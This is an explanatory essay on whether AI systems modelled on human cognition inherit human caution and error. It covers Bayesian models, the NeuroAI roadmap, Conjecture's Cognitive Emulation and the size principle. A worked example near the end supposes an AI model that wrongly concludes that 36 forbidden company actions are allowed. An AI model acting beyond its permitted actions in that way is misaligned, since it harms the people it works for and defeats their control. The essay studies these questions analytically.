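# Whether AI systems built on human cognitive models inherit human caution and human error

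## What a cognitive model is and what an AI could take from it

A cognitive model is a formal account of how people represent, learn, reason or decide, written precisely enough that a computer can run it and a psychologist can check its output against human behaviour. A cognitive architecture is a cognitive model meant to cover the whole mind, made of parts with defined interfaces. Psychologists build both to explain people. Some AI researchers would like to build artificial systems on them, because people often draw sensible conclusions from very little data and tend to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) hope this approach will produce systems that "inherit human-like inductive biases from the ground up".

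People also misjudge probabilities, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, so a system copied from them might do the same. The good traits and the bad ones often seem to share causes. Anyone who learns a new concept from two or three examples must be assuming a great deal that the examples do not show, and those assumptions will mislead wherever they are false. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018), a review of the field, describes one explanation of the classical errors of human judgement, which is that they come from prior assumptions that may be wrong in the psychologist's experiment but correct and helpful in ordinary life. To the extent that this is right, an engineer cannot simply copy the fast learning and leave out the errors.

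### A learner at two slot machines

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a model of behaviour as a set of equations that link what a person has experienced to what they will do next. Its running example is a player who repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing how often either one pays.

In a simplified version of the game, the player knows from long experience that the first machine pays one coin on 55% of plays. The second machine is unfamiliar. It is either good, paying one coin on 80% of plays, or bad, paying one on 20%. A model of this player needs a prior, a rule for updating it and a rule for choosing a machine.

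The prior is the probability that the player gives to each possibility before seeing any evidence. Suppose it is 0.5 for "good" and 0.5 for "bad". The updating rule is Bayes' rule. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis were true. In symbols, with h for the hypothesis and d for the data:

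P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(d) is the total probability of the data across all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. If the unfamiliar machine pays out on the first try, the probability that it is good becomes (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 0.8. This is the prior for the next play, and a second payout raises the probability to about 0.94. The calculation is sometimes easier in odds. A payout is four times as likely from a good machine as from a bad one, so each payout multiplies the odds on "good" by four, and each failure divides them by four.

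The last part turns beliefs into actions. After one payout, the player expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 coins per play from the unfamiliar machine, against 0.55 from the familiar one. A player who always took the better option would switch. Real people are less consistent than this, and modellers commonly use what they call a softmax rule, under which the better option is only the more likely choice:

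P(choose k) = exp(βVₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βVᵢ)

Here Vₖ is the expected payout of machine k, the sum runs over all the machines, and β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the player gets closer to always choosing the machine with the highest expected payout. With β = 5, the player above picks the unfamiliar machine about 66% of the time.

Psychologists can swap any of these parts for another and see which combination best predicts real choices. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* combines each of two learning rules with each of four choice rules in a task with four machines. The Bayesian learners consistently predicted choices better than the delta rule, a simpler learning rule that keeps no record of uncertainty and moves each machine's estimated value part of the way towards the latest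 result.

In the same game, researchers call it exploiting when a player takes the option that looks best now, and exploring when the player takes another option because the result may be informative. With one play left, the player should use the familiar machine, since its expected payout of 0.55 coins beats the 0.5 expected from the unfamiliar one before any evidence. With two plays left, it is slightly better to try the unfamiliar machine first, then stay after a payout or go back after a failure. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.115 coins, compared with 1.10 from playing the familiar machine twice. Information is worth more when there are more chances left to use it. This calculation assumes that a failed first try does no harm beyond a missed coin, which isn't a safe assumption when an AI system tries something new in the world.

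### When a useful assumption becomes an error

The player's prior is an example of an inductive bias. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) defines this, as is standard in machine learning, as any influence on a learner's conclusion other than the data. An inductive bias is not in itself an error, and every learner needs one because any finite set of data fits many conclusions. A cognitive bias, by contrast, is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as Bayes' rule or maximising expected utility.

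A sensible prior can lead to errors when the situation changes. Suppose nine in ten of the unfamiliar machines in the player's home town are bad, so the player has learned a prior of 0.1 for "good". One payout then raises the probability only to about 0.31, which is the right answer at home. In a town where half the machines are good, the right answer after one payout is 0.8. The player would still say 0.31, and an experimenter there would record a systematic error. The player reasons the same way in both towns, and the error comes from a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it later meets.

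Griffiths traces the shape of human assumptions to limits on time, computation and communication. A person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and even a full life offers less than a million hours of experience, so he argues that people need strong inductive biases. Each person must also solve every problem with one brain of fixed capacity, which leads people to break problems into parts. Because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, people rely on teaching, language and accumulated culture. In his view, the limit on computation also explains why people seem error-prone to psychologists and impressively efficient to computer scientists, an idea that researchers have developed under the name of resource rationality.

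Machines need not share any of these limits. Griffiths points out that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly what a person would produce by talking nonstop for more than 5,000 years. So there is no general reason to expect an AI to arrive at human inductive biases unaided. But a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth works under constraints much like ours, and Griffiths expects that such a machine might develop human-like characteristics without anyone copying them from people.

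### Three meanings of "conservatism"

Writers on both sides of the question call people, or the machines they hope to build, "conservative", but they mean at least three different things by it, and each belongs to a different part of the model above.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, often use "conservatism" to mean caution, or avoiding actions whose outcome is uncertain and possibly bad. Caution in this sense depends on the rule a system uses to choose actions. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Byrnes imagines a system that assembles plans out of familiar pieces, each with its own predicted reward. The system could score a whole plan by its best piece, its average or its worst piece. Suppose a plan's pieces score +5, +5 and −3, and doing nothing scores 0. The system carries out the plan if it uses the average, about +2.3, but does nothing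 if it uses the worst piece, −3, even though its beliefs are the same in both cases. Byrnes suspects that people weigh the pieces more evenly than the worst-piece rule does, so an engineer would be adding this caution rather than copying it from the brain.

A second meaning is narrow generalisation, extending a concept only slightly beyond the examples seen. This depends on the learner's prior and on which hypotheses it considers. *Conservative concept*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses a number game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to an unknown category. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that covers them, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" covers them and includes far fewer other numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still but useless, because it allows no new cases. A machine that must make a burrito after seeing five good ones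 faces the same problem. Its concept must be wide enough to include a sixth burrito but narrow enough to exclude a poisoned one, even if nobody thought to show it a poisoned example.

Since the 1960s, psychologists have used "conservatism" to mean that people change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Phillips and Edwards found this in three experiments, reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966). *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 1968) described the changes of opinion as orderly and usually proportional to the Bayesian figure. The best-known task uses two bags of chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back, and eight come up red. The probability that this is the mostly red bag is about 0.97. Most people said about 0.7, which is what Bayes' rule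 would give after a single red chip.

A modeler can represent this by raising the likelihood ratio (the factor of four in the slot machine game) to a power w. Setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and any lower value gives slow updating. An answer of 0.7 in the chip task corresponds to w = 0.25. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), a study of people who take advice from an AI, models several cognitive biases in this general way, with a separate weight on each factor in the inference.

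How slowly people update, however, depends on the strength of the evidence and the form of the question, so slow updating is not a fixed human constant that a machine could pick up. Phillips and Edwards saw the effect shrink as each piece of evidence became less informative. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. According to Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, people react too little to a signal when they judge the underlying state and too much when they use it to revise a forecast.

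A system that is conservative in one of the three senses can be reckless in another. In the slot machine example, suppose a player is 90% sure that the second machine is good and then sees it fail three times running. Under Bayes' rule the probability of "good" falls to about 0.12, and the player leaves. With w = 0.25 it falls only to about 0.76, so the player still expects 0.66 coins per play and stays. The "conservative" updater is more reckless here because slow updating delays the response to bad news as well as good. Narrow generalisation can also work against caution. A learner with a narrow concept of "safe to eat" will refuse many things, but a learner with an equally narrow concept of "poisonous", formed on one toxin, will serve a different toxin. A machine might also have a suitably narrow concept of a burrito and still try to build one with untested nanotechnology, which is why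 *Conservative concept* treats conservative plans separately from conservative concepts.

### How a human trait could get into a machine

There are five main routes, which differ in what the engineers actually copy.

- A hand-written model. Researchers write down the prior and the rules they believe people use, then build those into a system. The system need not look like the model. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) describes a method in which researchers draw many practice tasks from an explicit prior and train a network to learn each of them quickly, until the network behaves roughly as if it held that prior. The machine gets only what the researchers understood well enough to write down, and the paper concedes that in many areas it is far from settled which inductive biases people have.
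- Training on human choices or judgements. Here nobody needs a theory of the trait in advance. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) gives a recipe for fitting a prior directly to people's judgements about new concepts. Other systems drop the explicit prior and simply learn to predict what people choose. Either way the errors in the recorded answers go into the fit along with everything else.
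- Training on human text. Large language models learn to predict a vast body of writing, which contains human reasoning, human advice about being careful and human mistakes. But people write about a small and unrepresentative part of what they do, and a description of caution is not the same thing as cautious behaviour.
- Brain-like learning rules. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* sets out Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which can learn almost anything, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and reward signals. An engineer could copy the first and not the second. The result would learn somewhat as people do while pursuing whatever its makers had specified.
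- Full brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. This would copy the most and require the least understanding of what was being copied. It is also the most distant. Mineault and colleagues put the cost of simulating one second of activity in a detailed model of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons at about 500 processor-core hours, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

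A single system can combine these routes. A language model learns first from text and then, usually, from people's ratings of its answers, so a trait in the finished system might have come from either source or from neither.

### What inheritance requires

A resemblance between a person and a machine is weak evidence that the machine inherited anything. An AI system has inherited a human trait only if it really has the trait, the trait comes from what the engineers copied from people, and the trait persists under distribution shift and further training.

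Whether a system has a trait such as caution has to be judged from its behaviour, because a system that writes sensibly about the dangers of unfamiliar slot machines may still play them. Finding out where the trait came from requires a comparison, for example between two systems that differ only in whether they learned from timid or bold players. If both avoid the unfamiliar machine equally, the avoidance probably came from something else, perhaps a penalty that the designers wrote in or the kind of shared constraint that Griffiths describes for his space probe.

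Persistence is the hardest condition to meet, and it matters most for safety. Suppose that engineers train a network on the recorded choices of cautious players, and that the unfamiliar machines in those records always stood near the door. "Avoid machines whose payouts are uncertain" and "avoid machines near the door" then predict the data equally well, and testing with the same layout can't show which rule the network has learned. If the machines are moved, a network that learned the second rule will stop being cautious. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that a system can clone human behaviour through such shortcuts and then fail catastrophically outside the conditions it learned from. Further training is a separate threat, because if the engineers later reward the network only for its winnings, even genuine caution may wear away wherever bolder choices win more.

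Critics who predict that AI systems will inherit human error have to meet the same standard. If a network reproduces people's slow updating in tasks with chips and bags, but loses it after a little training on correct answers, it has not inherited the bias in a way that should worry engineers much.

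## The case for building AI on human cognition

Mineault and colleagues want to deliberately give AI systems human traits. They start from the difficulty of defining "safe" precisely enough for a computer to act on the definition. Without such a definition, engineers can't reliably build a safe system or check that they have one. But people often act sensibly in situations nobody described to them beforehand, and the paper attributes this partly to a small number of inductive biases. A machine with the same biases might also act sensibly without anyone having to list the situations in advance.

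The biases would make a learner favour reasonable interpretations of limited data, guide its exploration of new situations and give it defaults when it is uncertain. People understand, for example, that objects still exist when out of sight and that solid objects block each other, so they can explore an unfamiliar building without walking into the walls to learn that they are solid. Basic social biases likewise help people learn appropriate behaviour from very few examples. A formal description of these biases would also let researchers predict some unwanted behaviour before it occurred.

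Mineault and colleagues mostly cite evidence about ability in support of building AI on human cognition. Some prototypes with human-like biases have matched people on certain tasks where mainstream AI systems did much worse. Their paper doesn't report any test of whether those prototypes also take fewer risks.

### From human data to a working system

Writing the biases down has proved very hard outside small demonstrations, so the plan is to specify them indirectly. Researchers would choose a wide range of tasks, record how people perform them and train a machine learning model on the records. If the tasks are well chosen, the model should learn the biases by fitting the data.

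Under this plan, a good task is one where people far outperform AI, success depends on a broadly useful ability, and people and machines can use the same interface. The paper's main example is ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on small grids, on which language models still did worse than people when the paper appeared in 2024. The computer receives each grid as numbers, which the human player sees as colours. A large gap between people and machines on a task shows that people are more capable at it, but not necessarily more careful. A benchmark for caution would have to measure the damage a learner does while finding the answer.

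The human data would come from psychology experiments, video games and ordinary activity such as chess games or work on shared code, supplemented by data on animal behaviour. Researchers have already trained models on a large collection of risky choices, and others have fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on data from 160 psychology tasks. Mineault and colleagues consider the existing data insufficient, partly because many psychology tasks let people practise repeatedly under fixed rules. This matters a great deal for safety, because the human skill most worth copying is making a good decision the first time in a world that has changed. They therefore want experiments that introduce controlled changes partway through, including some in virtual reality that record where people look and how they move. Until such data exist, a model fitted to human behaviour will mostly learn what people do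 in tasks they have already practised.

The same data would then train three foundation models, which are large models that serve as a base for many uses. The table shows what each one does, using the game of two slot machines as an example.

| Model | Takes in | Puts out | In the slot machine game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A task and its context | The responses people would probably give | After one payout, a 66% chance of choosing the unfamiliar machine |
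| Cognitive | A task description, recorded behaviour or both | The source code of a program that represents the task as people do | A program with a prior of 0.5, the possible payout rates and a softmax rule |
| Inference | A prior, some data and a limit on computation | A conclusion that makes good use of the computation allowed | A probability of about 0.8 that the unfamiliar machine is good |

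The behavioural model predicts what people do without explaining it, and researchers could tune it to a particular individual. It would also stand in for human participants, so psychologists could test ideas without a new experiment each time. The cognitive model explains the behaviour. Its programs could run forwards to generate behaviour or backwards to infer which beliefs probably produced recorded behaviour. Mineault and colleagues suggest building it from an open language model that already writes code, then training that model further on existing psychological models and simulated data from the behavioural model. Written chains of human reasoning and eye-tracking records could also help.

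The inference model is necessary because exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for most realistic problems, so the system has to take shortcuts. Suppose that after one payout from the unfamiliar machine, the system can make only three random draws from its beliefs about that machine, and it reports the share that come up "good". All three will come up "good" about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), and the system will then treat as certain something that is only 80% likely. The shortcut saves computation but causes occasional overconfidence, which is the kind of trade-off that resource rationality describes.

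This model would be trained on two kinds of answers, which differ wherever people make mistakes. Some would come from exact or near-exact calculation, and others from experiments on what people believe before and after seeing evidence. In the task with the two bags of chips, the calculated answer is 0.97, while people answer about 0.7. Mineault and colleagues favour algorithms that approach the exact answer as computation increases. With such algorithms, errors that come from saving effort should shrink on a faster computer, while errors that come from a mistaken prior would remain.

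The plan calls for building a probabilistic programming language around the three models. Such a language lets a programmer write down uncertain quantities and have the computer infer their likely values from data. Several already exist, including Stan, Pyro and Gen. The new one would be able to use a large neural network as one of its uncertain components, come with a library of human inductive biases, and let researchers write a task itself as a program and account for the amount of computation required. Small prototypes exist for some of these features. The safety benefit is supposed to come from dividing the system into modules, such as perception, memory and planning, so that engineers can test each one and monitor what passes between them. This benefit is weaker if one of the modules is a large language model, because engineers can't read the module itself even if they can read the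 program that calls it.

Most of this was still a plan in 2024. The older languages, the early datasets and some prototypes existed, but the full suite of tasks, the three connected models and the complete new language had yet to be built. Mineault and colleagues thought the system was within reach of current technology, given expensive data collection, a lot of computing power and an engineering effort comparable to PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. The Amaranth Foundation, the philanthropic organisation that released the roadmap, was more guarded in its own summary, calling many of the neuroscience approaches speculative and saying that the field needs better theory about when and why imitating the brain makes AI safer. The need for better theory is the more important caveat, because all the engineering could succeed and still produce a system that is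 human-like in ways that don't make it safer.

### Keeping the good traits and leaving the bad ones

People may not be a good model for safe machines, a worry Mineault and colleagues address under the heading "Are Humans Safe?". They add war to favouritism and gullibility as human weaknesses, and accept that a naive copy of the brain's architecture would reproduce such weaknesses along with the strengths. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, would not settle the matter, because it raises hard questions about identity and values. A copy that gets some physical detail wrong or has different experiences could also behave quite differently from the original, just as identical twins can lead very different lives.

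Their answer is that researchers should copy selectively, using evidence to decide which beneficial properties to reproduce and avoiding the known pitfalls. The properties they single out here are robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want). Caution in new situations is not on this list, but it appears in the discussion of cognitive architectures as something such a system "could" include.

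Proponents say engineers can most easily select which human traits to include if they model the problem the brain solves or the procedure it uses, rather than its physical machinery. This seems right, because a programmer can change a prior from 0.1 to 0.5 by editing a line of code, but a simulation of billions of neurons has no such line.

Selective copying is harder to reconcile with learning the biases from data. Human data was attractive because nobody had to identify the biases first. But any favouritism in the records enters the model together with the common sense, so somebody has to identify the biases to choose which ones to keep. The cognitive model may help, because its output is a program that people can read. Mineault and colleagues want researchers to be able to study, modify and validate each module separately, so they would presumably remove the bad traits from the modules.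 Only experiments can show whether the good traits would survive the editing.

### Mistakes that people know how to handle

Even if selective copying never works very well, a flawed imitation of a person might be safer than an equally accurate machine if its mistakes were familiar. Writing in The Transmitter, Mineault describes a model that correctly identifies his dog Marvin as a chihuahua. After he adds a little carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to see, the model confidently identifies Marvin as a microwave. Workplaces have many procedures for dealing with people who get tired, misread a form or favour a friend, but none for catching this mistake, because employees don't make it.

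In 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, announced a research programme called Cognitive Emulation, which aimed in part to build AI systems that fail in ways people would recognise. The company wanted systems whose abilities people could predict and limit, and it proposed to build them by imitating human thought processes. It did not claim that it could give an AI good values. An emulation that played chess well would do so for the same reasons that people do. The company had no interest in simulating neurons, and any software could carry out the thinking as long as nothing unexplained went on in the background. It called computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and wanted developers to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it was.

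The safety argument depends on existing rules and institutions. Laws, for instance, are written on the assumption that everyone they apply to has roughly human abilities, and an AI that stayed within that range would not disrupt them. Conjecture's proposed test is that replacing the humans in any scheme with Cognitive Emulations should not break the scheme or drastically change how it behaves. A system that faced a task beyond its abilities would then fail roughly as a person would.

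The footnotes to the proposal qualify the case considerably. Conjecture did not think that humans are inherently aligned, or that human cognition would hold up in extremely unusual conditions, such as 100,000 years of self-improvement. It said the advantage is that people have long experience of the conditions in which human minds work tolerably well, or at least do limited damage. A malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster. The company also expected this route to powerful AI to be slower than the usual one.

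According to a further footnote, social and legal rules assume that people are constrained by emotion, culture and self-preservation as well as by limited ability. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, because Conjecture also wanted to leave out most human emotions, values and desires, which it regarded as separable from human-like thinking, so that users could easily point the system at new tasks. A fine deters people because they mind losing money. A system that had no such concerns could have strictly human abilities and still fail the replacement test.

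A reader's comment under the proposal disputed that people know how to build broadly beneficial and safe systems out of human-level parts, citing companies racing to develop AI and safety organisations that handed over their capabilities with few controls. This is a good objection to the proposal's stronger wording, although the footnotes claim only that people know roughly where human minds work and how badly they fail. Another objection in the comments was that making a system safe for the same reasons as humans seems to require understanding those reasons first, which is difficult. This objection is harder to answer, because an engineer who doesn't know what makes people hold back from harmful actions can't tell whether an emulation has it.

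Human mistakes could also have unfamiliar effects when machines make them in large numbers. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of the serious errors in a set of documents. If a second reviewer also misses 5%, independently of the first, only 0.25% of the errors get past both. But if both reviewers are copies of one AI system and overlook the same errors, 5% still get past. The second check would then catch nothing new, even if each copy were no worse than a person. Many human safeguards work partly because people differ from one another, and a system modeled on people does not automatically preserve those differences.

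Conjecture changed the programme before answering these questions. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024), the head of Conjecture, wrote that the company was now "all in" on Cognitive Emulation, but the work he described was rather different. Conjecture was breaking tasks into small steps, building combinations of language models and ordinary software that could do each step with "perfect accuracy", and joining the steps together for business customers. Given ten simple tasks in order, the system would complete all ten every time without being distracted. People do not work like this, and such a system would be valuable precisely because it lacked some human failings. Leahy gave no test results for reliability or safety.

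Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* likewise describes training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) presented the company's approach as "cognitive software" in December 2024. That same month, Conjecture published tutorials on making simple games with a tool called Tactics. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. We can learn little from this outcome about whether human-like failures are easier to manage, because the company had already turned to building systems that were not supposed to fail in human ways.

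### Reasoning that users recognise

People may also want an AI to think as they do, regardless of how it fails. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that many people prefer an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that truthfully reports its reasoning. In one of their examples, a physician who must use an AI to decide which dying patient receives a kidney might prefer a system that decides as the physician would when calm and rested to one that reaches similar decisions by an understandable but foreign method. The paper claims that some people and organisations may refuse to delegate important decisions to an AI that does not reason as they would, though it does not claim that an AI that does is always best.

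In one supporting study, dermatologists trusted a diagnostic AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. Keswani and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had asked people directly whether they wanted AI to think like them, so they ran a survey. They recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and excluded 8 who finished unusually quickly or slowly.

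Participants read about three types of AI. The "Process-Hidden" type cannot accurately explain its decisions. The "Machine-Reasoning" type can, but its reasoning may feel foreign and differs greatly from the participant's own. The "Human-Reasoning" type can also explain its decisions accurately, and it is designed to approach problems as a thoughtful, informed person would. Participants were told to assume all three were equally accurate.

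When participants were asked whether they could imagine any situation in which they would prefer the human-like system, 86.6% said yes. One imagined situation was enough for a yes, so the answers about particular uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority chose the human-like system in only 5 of 16 areas, including moral advice, bail, allocating scarce medical treatment and military targeting. Participants leaned towards the machine-reasoning system for fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting card fraud, and towards the process-hidden one for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. The descriptions may have skewed the results somewhat, since "thoughtful" and "informed" sound better than "foreign".

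Keswani and colleagues then asked participants about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents and about kidney allocation. Most rated accuracy essential. Just over a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter rated this very desirable. More than half rated it essential or very desirable that the system correct systematic errors or biases to which they themselves were prone, so many participants did not want a faithful copy of their own judgement.

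Elsewhere in the survey, participants rated how strongly various qualities would affect their trust, from 0 for no impact to 5 for a very strong impact. They rated every quality higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. The increase was 0.80 points for clear explanations, 0.76 for correction of biases and 0.65 for accuracy, but only 0.37 for deciding as the participant would. (The appendix gives p = 0.002 for that last increase, while the main text reports p < 0.001 for every quality.) Human-like reasoning did better when participants ranked whole systems for the car and kidney cases. They ranked an understandable, adjustable human-like system first, and preferred even an unadjustable human-like system to an adjustable machine-like one that was equally easy to understand.

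The survey measures which systems people prefer, not whether those systems are safe. Keswani and colleagues say the results are not enough to justify using AI in areas such as medical triage or warfare. Preference and safety could plausibly be linked, because users who understand a system's reasoning may be better at predicting where it will fail. But familiarity could also make them worse at this, because a person who shares a system's assumptions may find its mistakes convincing. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that reasons differently can catch errors that people miss. The survey also told participants to assume the systems were equally accurate, so it did not test the choice a hospital might really face, between a familiar system and a more accurate one.

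This AI is meant to resemble an idealised person. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who sincerely values educational diversity but whose decisions strongly favour graduates of elite universities. A model trained only on those decisions would learn the favouritism. The researchers would rather show the manager the conflict and ask which reasoning the system should follow. This is a sensible way to avoid copying errors, but the resulting system would be less like ordinary human behaviour, which is what the roadmap's data would record. It also offers little help with caution, because people need to be cautious mainly when they lack time or information, and the system would model how they decide when they have enough of both.

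### Claims that experiments could test

The proposals depend on several claims that could be true or false independently of one another. Each could be put to an experiment.

1. People are cautious in the situations that matter. Researchers could give people and a program that simply maximises expected reward the same unfamiliar task, in which some actions cause a serious loss, and compare how often each causes one.
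2. A machine can acquire this caution from human data, as a comparison with an otherwise identical system trained without such data would show.
3. The caution survives new surroundings and further training that rewards results alone.
4. Engineers can remove a human error without losing the good trait that came with it. If correcting a system's prior also makes it slower to learn or more reckless, selective copying has failed in that case.
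5. Existing safeguards catch human-like mistakes more easily. Researchers could take a human-like system and a conventional one that make equally many serious errors, run both through ordinary review and count the errors that get past. The trial should include many copies working at once.
6. Familiar reasoning makes people better supervisors. Users would look for planted mistakes in the work of equally accurate systems. If they trust the human-like one more but find fewer of its mistakes, the claim is false.
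7. Copying people works better than building caution in directly. Here the comparison is with a system that has an explicit rule against risky actions, and the two must be equally useful, since a machine that does nothing is very cautious.

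## Drawing conclusions from few examples

People can often work out what a new word or rule covers from two or three examples, even though those examples fit many different meanings. Bayesian models of cognition explain this partly by the learner's prior expectations and partly by the learner's assumptions about where the examples came from. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) formalizes the assumption about the examples as the size principle.

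Suppose a teacher picks each example at random from everything a concept covers, and may pick the same thing twice. If the concept covers ten things, each has a one in ten chance of being picked. For a concept h that covers all of the n examples, the likelihood is

P(examples | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

If a concept h leaves out even one example, its likelihood is zero. Among concepts that fit all the examples, smaller ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage multiplies with every further example.

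Suppose an AI assistant has to learn what it may do on a company's computers. A narrow rule permits 4 actions, and a broad rule permits those 4 and 36 others. The supervisor demonstrates three permitted actions, all among the 4. Their likelihood is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/40)³, or 1 in 64,000, under the broad one. If the assistant at first thought the two rules equally probable, it now favours the narrow rule by 1,000 to 1. The probability that any given one of the other 36 actions is permitted falls from 50% to 9% after the first example and to about 0.1% after the third. Even if the assistant had started by favouring the broad rule by 99 to 1, it would now favour the narrow one by about 10 to 1.

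Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) applied this reasoning to word learning. Someone who hears a new word for a single dalmatian can't tell whether it means dalmatians or dogs in general. If the word is used for three dalmatians, it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to be dalmatians if it meant dogs in general, so both adults and young children narrow the meaning to dalmatians.

The size principle produces narrow generalisation only if the learner has narrow concepts to choose from. If the supervisor demonstrates a fifth action, this eliminates the narrow rule, and an assistant that knows only two rules will then accept all 40 actions. An assistant that also considered a rule permitting exactly those 5 would favour it over the broad rule by more than 4,000 to 1 after four examples.

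### What the learner assumes about the teacher

The figure of 1,000 to 1 also depends on the supervisor picking the examples from the permitted actions. Suppose instead that the assistant picks three actions for reasons of its own and asks about each, and the supervisor says yes every time. If all three are among the 4, the supervisor would have said yes under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the assistant should still give the other 36 actions a 50% chance of being permitted. Psychologists call the first arrangement strong sampling and the second weak sampling.

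A learner that isn't sure which arrangement it faces can give some weight to each. Suppose 100 actions are possible, and each example has a 10% chance of coming from a helpful teacher and a 90% chance of being an arbitrary action that turned out to be permitted. Each example then favours the narrow rule by a factor of about 3, and three examples favour it by about 26 to 1. So a learner can generalise quite narrowly without being confident that its teacher is helpful.

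Real supervisors rarely choose examples at random, so the assistant may misread them. A supervisor who demonstrates the three actions that come up every day will teach it to refuse the other 36, which is annoying but probably harmless. The same mistake is much worse with prohibitions. If the supervisor names the first three forbidden actions that come to mind, the assistant will conclude, at odds of 1,000 to 1, that the company forbids only 4 actions rather than 40, and it will treat the other 36 as allowed. An engineer who wanted caution would have the assistant read permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly, but the size principle favors a narrow reading of both.

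A more ambitious remedy is to give the machine a model of the person advising it. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2026) turned a pretrained language model into a probabilistic model of the advice people give when they hold particular beliefs. Their agents use this model to treat advice as evidence about how an environment works, and combine that evidence with their own experience. Such an agent could in principle account for supervisors who mention only the common cases, but it would also inherit any mistakes in its model of how people give advice.

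### Expecting causes to work every time

Other human assumptions are about the world rather than the teacher. In a 2017 talk, *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, Griffiths describes how people judge whether one thing causes another. Ordinary statistical tests check for any dependence between two variables, but people assume that a cause makes its effect much more likely and produces it nearly every time. These assumptions simplify the problem enough that a few observations can settle it.

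Assuming that causes almost always produce their effects helps a learner find out which switch turns on a lamp, but it is dangerous when a switch starts a fire one time in ten. If the learner assumes that any dangerous switch would start a fire 95% of the time, the chance of three harmless presses from such a switch is 0.05³, so seeing three counts as evidence of about 8,000 to 1 that the switch is safe. But a switch that starts a fire one time in ten will give three harmless presses 73% of the time, so the learner would nearly rule out a real hazard on weak evidence.

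A bias that points a learner towards some solutions points it away from others, so no learner can be good at learning everything. Griffiths calls this a principle of conservation of learning. Adults, for example, assume by default that two possible causes work independently, each able to set off a machine by itself. Children are less committed to assumptions like this and are more flexible learners as a result.

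The speed and the error come from the same assumption, so it is difficult to copy only the good traits. Weakening the assumption would make the machine better at noticing rare hazards, but it would then need more data to learn about lamps. An engineer could use different assumptions for harmful and harmless effects, but would have to know beforehand which effects are harmful.

### Putting a prior into a machine

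*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) is the best-known early attempt to build human assumptions into a machine. Its model represents a handwritten character as a small program for drawing it, made of pen strokes and the relations between them. The model learned what strokes are typically like from a set of alphabets. It was then given one example of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a conventional neural network. The researchers could build this model because they already understood how people draw letters, and few human abilities are understood that well.

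McCoy and Griffiths wanted to combine a hand-written prior with the flexibility of a neural network. The 2025 version of *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* uses formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule. One contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior builds rules from basic operations, such as "one or more copies of", and gives a higher probability to rules that need fewer operations.

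To transfer this prior to a network, the researchers ran 25,000 rounds of training, each with a language drawn from the prior. In every round, a copy of the network trained on some strings from the language and then predicted others. The training program used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn more easily. The resulting weights let the network learn new languages quickly.

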